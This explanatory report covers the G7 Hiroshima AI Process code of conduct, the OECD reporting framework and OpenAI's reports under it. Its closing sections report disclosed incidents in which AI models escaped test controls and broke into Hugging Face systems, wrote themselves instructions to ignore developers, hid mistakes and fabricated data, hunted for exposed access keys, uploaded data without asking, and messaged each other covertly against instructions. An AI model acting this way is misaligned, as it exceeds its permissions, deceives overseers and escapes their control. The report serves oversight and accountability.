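# OpenAI, Japan and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process: the code of conduct and OpenAI's reports under it

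## What is the Hiroshima AI Process, and what does its code of conduct ask of AI developers?

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is a Group of Seven (G7) initiative on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Japan launched it in May 2023, during its G7 presidency. Its main product for AI companies is a voluntary Code of Conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they apply the Code. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has published two.

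The G7 is a forum of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The presidency rotates every year, and the leaders' statements are not legally binding. Because the G7 has no permanent staff, it often hands technical work to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects data and drafts policy standards for its mostly wealthy member countries. The OECD adopted its own AI principles in 2019, and the G7 built on them.

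### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima AI Process as the G7's response to the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) in early 2023. The group's digital ministers discussed AI governance at the end of April, and its leaders adopted the process at their Hiroshima summit on 20 May, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. A voluntary code suited Japan, the summit's host. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes Japan's approach at home as sector by sector, with voluntary guidelines for business.

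The rest of the work took about six months. On 7 September the ministers welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October the leaders released the Code of Conduct and a set of Guiding Principles, and in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) they called on developers to commit to the Code. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which consists of the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation. The leaders then endorsed the Framework too.

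The Guiding Principles and the Code share the same 11 headings, but the Code gives detailed guidance under each heading where the Principles have a sentence. The October version of the Principles was for organisations developing advanced AI. The December statement of the G7 (2023) ministers extended the Principles to all "AI actors", including users, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a 12th principle on improving digital literacy and sharing information about emerging risks. The Code still applies only to developers, so a hospital that just buys a chatbot falls under the Principles but not the Code, while OpenAI falls under both.

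### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. It contains no measure, such as the computing power used in training, for deciding which systems qualify.

Action 1 is the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal tests and independent external ones. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, is the G7's main example. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, above all before release. Developers should also try to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and document what they did. The G7 lists seven kinds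 of risk that deserve attention "as appropriate":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, with the caveat that the same abilities can be useful for defence
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
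- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect up to an entire city or field of activity

Under action 1, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not specify which tests a developer should run, who counts as an independent tester, or what result should keep a model off the market.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties to people who find them, and to keep records of reported incidents.

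Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should include details of the evaluations for safety, security and human-rights risks; the system's abilities and significant limits; an assessment of its effects on society; and the results of red teaming. It should also be clear enough for users and deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use) to interpret the system's output. A system card, which some developers publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards, can serve as this report.

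The item on red teaming is the closest the Code comes to addressing the decision to release a system, since it concerns tests of whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". Publishing the results gives outsiders a basis for holding the developer to account, but the G7 set no template or minimum level of detail. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a standard format so that readers can compare companies, and suggest modelling it on a British standard for public-sector algorithms. The reports for each release are separate from the OECD's later questionnaire, in which an organisation describes its practices as a whole.

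Under action 4, developers should share information with each other and with governments, civil society and academia. The G7 mentions evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also set up or join bodies that work on common standards and tools. Sharing can help because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, and the second company can only prepare if it hears about the first case.

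The Code is least precise about incident reporting. It doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an authority to receive the report. Developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. A company that found a dangerous capability and kept quiet for months could argue that sharing was not yet appropriate, and the text would not settle whether it was right. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to define a common format for incident reports, which would solve part of the problem.

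The next two actions concern a developer's internal organisation. Action 5 is to write, publish and update policies on governance, risk management and privacy, including how users' prompts are handled, and to train staff in them. Action 6 is to guard against break-ins, hacking and insider threats. It applies in particular to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Developers should store weights in a secure environment and limit access to them.

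Action 7 is to help people recognise AI-generated content, through watermarks or other marks of origin, "where technically feasible". The mark should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Action 8 is to prioritise research on reducing risks and to invest in practical safeguards. Action 9 is to prioritise AI systems that address major global problems, notably climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy.

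Under Action 10, developers should contribute to international technical standards and use them where appropriate. Under Action 11, they should manage the quality of training data to limit harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The wording weakens towards the end of the list. Organisations "commit" to certain measures on testing and research, but the G7 only encourages "appropriate safeguards" on copyright, one of the most disputed questions in generative AI.

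### What kind of instrument it is

The Code is soft law, a written standard that the G7 expects organisations to follow but that no court or agency enforces as such. No regulator checks compliance, and breaches carry no penalty. Organisations should follow the Code "in line with a risk-based approach", which means taking greater precautions with more dangerous systems. The EU's AI Act is also based on risk, but EU legislators decided which systems count as high-risk and banned some outright. The Code sets no threshold that triggers a duty and leaves each developer to judge the risk of its own systems.

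The Code also lets jurisdictions "take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, so the EU can legislate and Japan can issue guidelines without either departing from the text. The G7 asked organisations to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. It promised to review the document as the technology changes and to propose ways of monitoring how organisations apply it. This promise led to the OECD questionnaire.

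One passage of the Code comes close to a prohibition. It says organisations should not build or release advanced AI in ways that damage democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage criminal use, or seriously endanger safety, security or human rights. The G7 calls such uses "not acceptable", but the passage names no specific product or practice and still uses "should". The only "must" in the document applies to states, which must respect their obligations under human rights law. The Code says only that companies "should also comply" with the law.

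### The case for a voluntary code, and the case against

The best argument for this design is that the G7 members could agree on it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' AI policies as of 2024. The EU had a comprehensive binding law and Canada was considering one, while the United States, Japan and Britain preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. A company selling in all these places faces overlapping and sometimes different duties. The two scholars found that the Code's content already overlapped heavily with each member's policies, and they argue that it could serve as a shared reference point, for instance when the EU writes the codes of practice that accompany its AI Act. But texts this general overlap easily, and agreement that developers should manage risk is little evidence that a test that satisfies one government would satisfy another.

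Voluntary texts can still have practical effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that companies may adopt them in anticipation of later regulation, that businesses can refer to them in contracts, and that they can influence decisions about civil liability. Voluntary texts are also quick to produce. The G7 completed the Code a little over five months after the summit, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024. The ministers emphasized this speed in December 2023, writing that "democracies can act quickly". A voluntary code is also easier to spread, because a government outside the G7 can support it without changing any laws.

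Habuka and Socol de la Osa nevertheless think the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They would add a glossary, criteria for deciding which systems are "advanced", and a method for sorting systems by risk. They also want some form of redress, since the Code gives people harmed by an AI system no route to a remedy. They propose a more detailed second version, with options such as certification and regular audits.

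The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society group, goes further by urging governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. In a June 2025 statement on CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* page, the group's president, Merve Hickok, and its founder, Marc Rotenberg, welcomed the process but told the G7 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". They want the law to include red lines for AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that evade human control.

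These are separate complaints. A far more detailed Code would still be optional, and a law that copied the present wording would be hard to enforce because a court would have to work out what "appropriate" testing means. The G7 largely concedes both points by describing the Code as a bridge to more detailed rules. The Code's value therefore depends a great deal on what governments and companies do with it afterwards.

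### The Friends Group and the Partners Community

Since 2023, Japan has put much of its effort into widening support for the process. On 2 May 2024 Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support "the spirit" of the process. It began with 49 countries and regions. By March 2026 it had 66, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, though only 34 took part in that month's meeting in Tokyo. Members outside the rich world include Kenya, Nigeria, Viet Nam, India and Indonesia. China is not on the full list the ministry published in October 2025.

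In February 2025 Japan launched a parallel body for companies and other organisations, the Partners Community. It had 16 founding members and had grown to 38 by March 2026. It aims to help Friends Group governments understand and apply the process, and to encourage developers to report under the OECD scheme. Membership brings no financial or other obligations, according to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a set of Japanese-language slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

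OpenAI was one of the 16 founders, was still listed in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and is included by CAIDP among the members in 2026. Its role in the current programme looks modest. In the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo, OpenAI is one of the organisations leading an effort to share knowledge about putting AI to use. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft share that task but also lead work on AI governance and transparency, and each describes its contribution in an annex, where OpenAI has no entry.

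## How does the reporting work, and how has OpenAI taken part?

The G7 promised in 2023 to monitor how organisations apply the Code, and it began this work in 2024 under Italy's presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the group's industry, technology and digital ministers agreed to develop a way to monitor this. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to design it, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups.

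The OECD tried out the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in auditing AI. None came from France or Italy, although both are G7 members. The OECD (2024) hoped that a common form would make companies easier to compare and would simplify reporting for those operating in several countries.

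The G7 agreed on the final questionnaire in December 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* by two Japanese officials, Teramura and Iida (2025). The OECD launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

One of the two, Yoichi Iida, explained the thinking behind the scheme at a University of Tokyo event that November. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) reports that he expected companies to describe their own practices for users, markets and policymakers to read, and hoped the resulting trust would bring the companies business. The scheme has no inspectors, so its influence depends on whether anyone reads the reports and acts on them.

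### The first questionnaire

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each section to particular actions in the Code:

| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code | An example of what the OECD asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Tests of whether a system is ready to leave development |
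| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of model weights, privacy and copyright |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which test results the organisation publishes |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Staff training, and sharing information about incidents |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 | Watermarks and other labels on AI-generated content |
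| 6. Research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research on safety, security and bias |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Digital literacy and the UN's development goals |

Most actions come up in more than one section. A reader who wants to know how a company shares information about risks (action 4) has to look in four places.

The figure of 39 understates the work, because many of the questions have several parts. One question on security has five, ranging from the storage of model weights to whether the organisation has a programme for detecting insider threats. The only yes-or-no question was whether the organisation uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. Companies answered nearly everything else in their own words.

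In its questionnaire, the OECD let organisations define for themselves what the G7 had left vague. The first question was how the organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a term from the Code. The answers can be informative, since a company has to reveal what it worries about. But each company reports on itself against standards it chose, so two reports can both sound reassuring even if those standards are quite different.

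### From submission to publication

An organisation can file a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, or in one that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a set of Japanese-language slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists these conditions. Organisations of any size and, in practice, any line of work can file. For example, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea published a report ten days before OpenAI did.

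The organisation fills in the form online and in English, which Iida called a considerable burden for Japanese companies. The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires the organisation to answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Arisa Ema, the University of Tokyo scholar whose laboratory produced a handbook for companies filing reports, told the November event that companies can write "not applicable" or describe what they are still considering. She would rather see a company report early and improve each year than wait until its arrangements are complete.

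Even so, the form can be hard for a small firm to complete. Naohiro Furukawa had been the only person responsible for AI governance at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, since 2020. Furukawa told the same event that some questions were difficult to interpret, such as what counted as "unreasonable risk". But working through them also exposed matters that Furukawa had overlooked.

OECD secretariat staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered all the questions, and that links and other supporting materials are accessible, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may request supporting information that it will not publish, but a company that answered every question vaguely or wrongly could still pass these checks.

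The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. In a disclaimer beside its list of reports, the OECD makes that organisation solely responsible for accuracy and forbids it to include confidential information. The ban on confidential information limits what readers can learn, particularly about security. A developer can explain in general terms how it guards its model weights, but it has good reason to keep secret most of the details an outsider would need to judge those defences.

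Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the form are listed under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that a listing is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or a certification that it complies with the Code. OpenAI's listing therefore shows that it answered the questions, but the OECD has not confirmed that its answers are correct.

Organisations are supposed to complete the form at least every 12 months. The OECD can delist an organisation that fails to do so, ignores a request for further information, or turns out to be based in an ineligible place. It can also delist one that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. This last ground is the closest the scheme comes to penalising broken commitments. But the secretariat does not check the substance of reports, so someone else would probably have to notice the discrepancy, and the OECD's published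 rules contain no complaints procedure.

### Version 2.0

By November 2025 the OECD was planning to revise the reporting form. At a meeting in Paris, its staff proposed replacing some of the free text with set answers and adapting the form to different kinds of organisation. Japan's representative, Yukio Teramura, asked for more consideration for smaller firms and a presentation that was easier for readers. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the OECD announced a pilot of the new form at the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting in March 2026. Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot.

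The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It keeps the same seven sections but changes some of the questions, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, a summary of a Japanese guide for new filers. Organisations now tick boxes for some answers and write others. They can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. The form now also covers agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

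The other big change is that version 2.0 separates model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models) and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. In its press release, the OECD (2026) emphasised small and medium-sized firms, which rarely train large models but often use them.

Set answers should save these firms time, and they make it easier to count how many organisations follow a given practice, but a ticked box gives readers less information than a good paragraph would. The scheme now also extends beyond the Code it was meant to monitor, because companies that only use AI can report through a framework based on actions the G7 addressed to developers.

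### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. By late May 2026 more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 new reports, and it added four more in November.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 returned in the October batch. No French organisation had reported in 2025, but France supplied nine of the 31 reports in October, more than any other country. One came from RATP, the Paris public transport operator. Holding the G7 presidency may have helped France. Italy has also held the presidency, and oversaw the design of the framework, but neither it nor Britain had an organisation in the listing on 30 November 2026.

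Pledges have not reliably predicted who reports. Only about 20 of the organisations on the May list of pledgers had a 2026 report in the listing by 30 November. Of the others, SoftBank and Amazon had only their 2025 reports, and the French developer Mistral had none. A SoftBank representative had told the Tokyo event a year earlier that the company considered the process indispensable to the healthy adoption of AI. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT were not on the May list but reported in 2026.

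The missing companies may simply be late, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Amazon also pledged to join the first round, and its report appeared on 31 October 2025, more than six months after the deadline for inaugural reports. The cut-off for the OECD's next analysis now matters more than that deadline. In July 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page listed the cut-off as 1 September 2026. It has reportedly moved to 15 January 2027, which would give the missing companies more time.

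### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's public support for the process appears to begin in April 2024, about six months after the G7 released the Code. No statement from 2023 has been found. When OpenAI (2024) opened its Tokyo office, its first in Asia, it praised Japan's government as "a key global voice on AI policy" and noted that Japan had chaired the Hiroshima AI Process. The announcement was mostly about customers and a version of GPT-4 adapted to Japanese. OpenAI did not mention the Code or promise to follow it.

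The following month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part online in the launch of the Friends Group. A photograph in the Japanese ministry's slides shows him on screen.

OpenAI then took part in the OECD's pilot, but there is little public information about what it did there. The British government's overview names the participating countries but not the organisations. The OECD (2025) credited some of the largest developers with an "instrumental" part in the pilot, without specifying which ones. OpenAI later wrote that it had "contributed", but gave no details. A representative of NEC, a Japanese technology company that also joined the pilot, told the Tokyo event that NEC wanted industry's views to count while officials were still designing the scheme. OpenAI may have had similar reasons, but it has not explained them.

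When the OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025, OpenAI was one of 13 companies that had pledged to complete it. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on 15 April, the deadline. OpenAI was also among 11 reporting companies that gave interviews to University of Tokyo researchers, according to slides by Tokyo College (2025). The researchers discussed their findings with companies in Tokyo that June and presented them at an OECD event a week later.

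On 2 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Japan's Digital Agency, the government body responsible for digital public services. The agency would offer civil servants Gennai, an AI tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI devoted a paragraph of the announcement to the Hiroshima AI Process, which it described as promoting "inclusive international governance on AI". OpenAI mentioned its contribution to the pilot but not the report it had published under the finished scheme less than six months before.

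OpenAI's two most prominent statements about the process both came in announcements about its business in Japan. The support may be sincere, but a company opening an office in a country or supplying its government has obvious reasons to praise that government's diplomacy. The reports are stronger evidence of commitment because they took work and outsiders can check them against OpenAI's conduct.

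In May 2026 OpenAI pledged to report under version 2.0, and the OECD published OpenAI's second report on 2 October. This was nearly 18 months after the first was published, well over the 12 months in the OECD's rules. Others also went over 12 months. The OECD launched the new form more than a year after most of the first reports came out, and then published all the new reports from the spring and summer on a single day.

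### The Tokyo office and the American company

OpenAI in the United States did nearly everything in this record. The OECD lists both reports under that country, the first under the name OpenAI and the second under OpenAI Opco, LLC. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* shows OpenAI LLC as the member of the Partners Community. By October 2025, the American companies Oracle and Box had instead joined the community through their Japanese businesses.

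OpenAI Japan's role is less clear. Tadao Nagasaki became its president in April 2024. His job was mainly commercial but included building a local team for public affairs and other functions. That team may well have dealt with the ministry or helped with the reports, but no public remarks about the process by Nagasaki or his Tokyo colleagues have surfaced.

OpenAI also has a link with Japanese officials on safety outside the Hiroshima AI Process. On 29 May 2026, the day after the launch of version 2.0, Japan's AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI that is separate from the OECD scheme.

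### The process in OpenAI's wider policy work

Outside Japan, OpenAI has said little about the process. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on 3 June, less than a week after its second pledge. On safety, it endorsed state laws in California, New York and Illinois, called for a federal framework, and said it was the first American company to sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It also cited its voluntary agreements with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. The Hiroshima AI Process does not appear in the agenda or in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, a post from the same month that lists the standards bodies and industry groups OpenAI works with.

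These omissions are only weak evidence of indifference. OpenAI described the agenda as "not exhaustive", and the OECD scheme collects reports rather than setting standards. Still, OpenAI included other voluntary arrangements, so a preference for binding law does not fully explain the omissions.

In a paper from 9 September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, committed the company to advocating compatible international approaches to measuring AI's capabilities, managing its risks and deciding when to slow development (Lehane, 2026). He did not mention the G7's existing code or the report that OpenAI would publish under it three weeks later. The omission is more striking here because international rules are one of the paper's main subjects. Lehane also argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands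 more than voluntary commitments", and asked the US Congress for mandatory safety requirements.

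## What did OpenAI report?

OpenAI answered all 39 questions in its first report, published on 15 April 2025. Bogen and colleagues list the report at 30 pages, compared with 28 for Google, 60 for Microsoft and 10 for Anthropic. Length is a poor guide to content here, because much of OpenAI's report consists of links and descriptions of policies it had already published. The most useful answers contain a number, a name or a rule that a reader can check.

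### Risk and testing

The OECD's first question was how a company defines and classifies risks. OpenAI answered with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before OpenAI can deploy it, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The Critical rule applies earlier because a dangerous enough model could do harm even if OpenAI never deployed it, for instance if someone stole it.

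For other risks, OpenAI described a more ordinary corporate system. It estimates how likely a risk is and how much damage it could do, then classes it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds for these classes. It also admitted that some risks are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgement for them.

OpenAI's answer on red teaming is more concrete. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. They tested successive versions of the model over several months. But GPT-4o was nearly a year old when the report appeared, and OpenAI gave no such figures for its later models.

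OpenAI also reported that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes test its models, as do two independent groups, METR and Apollo. Apollo tested the reasoning model o1 for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. METR tested how well o1 could work autonomously and carry out AI research. OpenAI includes such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It did not explain how much time or access these organisations get, or whether a bad result from one of them could stop a launch.

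### Security and training data

In the second section, OpenAI reported that its board's Safety and Security Committee oversees its defences against hacking, physical intrusion and insider threats. Only staff whose jobs require it can use unreleased model weights. A dedicated team looks for insider threats, and an independent auditor reviews security at least once a year. OpenAI also pointed to six measures for securing AI infrastructure, such as trusted computing for AI chips. It wrote that it had "published" these measures, which does not necessarily mean it has put them all in place.

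On copyright, OpenAI said it leaves out websites it has identified as hosting pirated material, as well as sites whose owners have opted out. Owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers what they may collect, so the opt-out protects only owners who know about it and use it. OpenAI said it also removes duplicates from its data so that models are less likely to memorise particular passages, trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters their output.

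OpenAI was less forthcoming about what the training data contains. It said its system cards describe the sources "at a high level", to balance public disclosure against protecting trade secrets. For example, the card for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released the day after its report, names public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The Stanford centre gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The OECD also asked how companies source data annotation, the work of labelling examples for a model to learn from, but OpenAI's answer does not cover this.

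### Governance, labels and research

OpenAI reported that before a major launch, senior leaders from across the company review the safety evaluations and make recommendations to management. A Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft also reviews the launch "in certain circumstances". OpenAI did not specify which circumstances, so readers cannot tell which models the board reviewed.

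The section on labelling is one of the most specific. OpenAI attaches "content credentials", which are cryptographically signed data about where a file came from, to images and videos from DALL·E 3, GPT-4o's image generator and Sora. The credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and OpenAI sits on its steering committee. OpenAI also adds hard-to-remove watermarks to audio from Voice Engine, its custom voice product, and had developed visible watermarks for Sora. It acknowledged that credentials depend on wide adoption, since a label does little if other websites delete it or don't show it. It mentioned no watermark for text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces.

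OpenAI cited research on explaining what happens inside language models and on whether ChatGPT treats different groups of users fairly. It also said its chief economist, who joined in November 2024, had started to study AI's effects on the economy. Much of its joint research on economic and social effects was still "in preliminary stages".

The last section gives examples, most of which are other organisations' projects that use OpenAI's technology. Digital Green, a non-profit, was working with India's agriculture ministry to bring an AI farming adviser to 12 states. In Kenya, Kytabu was testing a learning app in ten schools. An OpenAI programme was giving eight non-profits money, technical advice and credits for using its models. OpenAI described what these projects do but gave no measured results.

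OpenAI reported nothing about climate change, which the G7 named as a priority in action 9. The OECD asked about environmental risks in one section and environmental benefits in the next, and OpenAI answered both questions by writing about economics and education.

OpenAI also didn't mention Japan, which started the process, though it mentioned officials or projects in more than a dozen countries, from Iceland to Botswana. The words "G7" and "Hiroshima" appear in the title but in none of the answers.

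### Answers that lead elsewhere

Four of the answers do little more than refer to other answers. In the oddest of these, OpenAI answered question 6c, on projects that advance AI safety and tools for evaluating risk, by referring readers to 5b, its answer on labels and watermarks. This may well have been a mistake, since its long answer to 6a, on safety research, would have fitted much better. OECD staff do not assess the substance of answers, so they would not necessarily have caught it.

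OpenAI answered "yes" to the form's one yes-or-no question, which was whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. It left the box for further comments at the end of the section empty, so readers don't know which reports it uses or whether any of them has changed its practice.

The heavy use of links can also make it hard to tell which rules OpenAI was reporting on in April 2025. Some links lead to fixed documents, such as the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Others lead to pages that OpenAI updates, such as its usage policies, so anyone who follows them later will find the current rules, which may have changed since the report.

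### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI reported that it publishes system cards for "our frontier models and other significant launches". In the next paragraph it qualified this, saying that it "typically" publishes them for significant releases that advance the frontier of capabilities or bring new risks.

The day before, on 14 April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a card. The article appeared on the same day that the OECD published OpenAI's report.

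The release is consistent with OpenAI's cautious wording, but it conflicts with the broader promise if GPT-4.1 was a "significant" launch, and there is a good case that it was. In *GPT-4.1*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding tests and could take in more than a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.5 less than two months earlier. But GPT-4.1 was at first available only to developers, and a model can be better at coding without being more dangerous.

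OpenAI did not clearly break its word or depart from the Code. Action 3 also applies to "significant" releases, a term the G7 did not define. But a reader of the report could not have predicted whether GPT-4.1 would get a system card, because that depended on whether OpenAI considered the model frontier.

OpenAI repeated its explanation the following month, when it brought the model to ChatGPT. It also promised to publish results of its internal safety tests more often and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub for them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage. The hub gives outsiders some of the information they would otherwise look for in a system card.

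### The old and new Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April. The description in the OECD report mixes the new version with the old one.

In the earlier beta version, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards, and recorded the grades on a scorecard. OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored High after safeguards. The new version has only the High and Critical levels, and it lets OpenAI deploy a High model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories, added AI self-improvement, and replaced the scorecard with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

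OpenAI gave the OECD the new rule, but its report still used terms from the beta, including "scorecard", "post-mitigation risk" and tests for "model autonomy". The most likely explanation is that staff drafted the answers while colleagues were finishing the revision. The report is therefore accurate about the main rule but gets some of the details wrong.

The OECD report also presents the safeguards as a plain requirement, omitting an important exception. Under the new framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

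### Incidents, from "when appropriate" to fixed deadlines

OpenAI gave a vague answer about how it handles incidents. Question 4f, which corresponds to action 4 of the Code, asked whether a company shares information about AI incidents "as appropriate" and whether it reports them publicly.

OpenAI answered that it does so "when appropriate". It listed direct contact with customers, partners and researchers, legally required disclosures, public posts about incidents "with broader impact", and voluntary projects such as sharing red teaming results. It added that it balances transparency against security and confidentiality. The G7's Code and the OECD's question both use the phrase "as appropriate", but neither the G7, the OECD nor OpenAI defined what counts as appropriate.

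In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide what "when appropriate" meant. In July it disclosed that models had escaped their controls during a test and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It did not at first disclose a second case, which became known as the wiki incident, in which its agents misbehaved on the public internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI argued that the breach had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki incident had looked like a research finding. The distinction is reasonable, but it also shows that "when appropriate" could allow both prompt disclosure and weeks of silence.

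OpenAI then conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, in a post that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI* quotes. It published the standards on 16 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model behaves in ways its developers or users did not want. OpenAI released reports on six cases at the same time, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described:

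- An unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in the summaries it used to keep track of its work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the company earnings it was looking for, it made the figures up.
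- On two occasions, models uploaded data or an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting sites so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI wrote that it had observed these cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, 11 months before the announcement. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour months after it happened.

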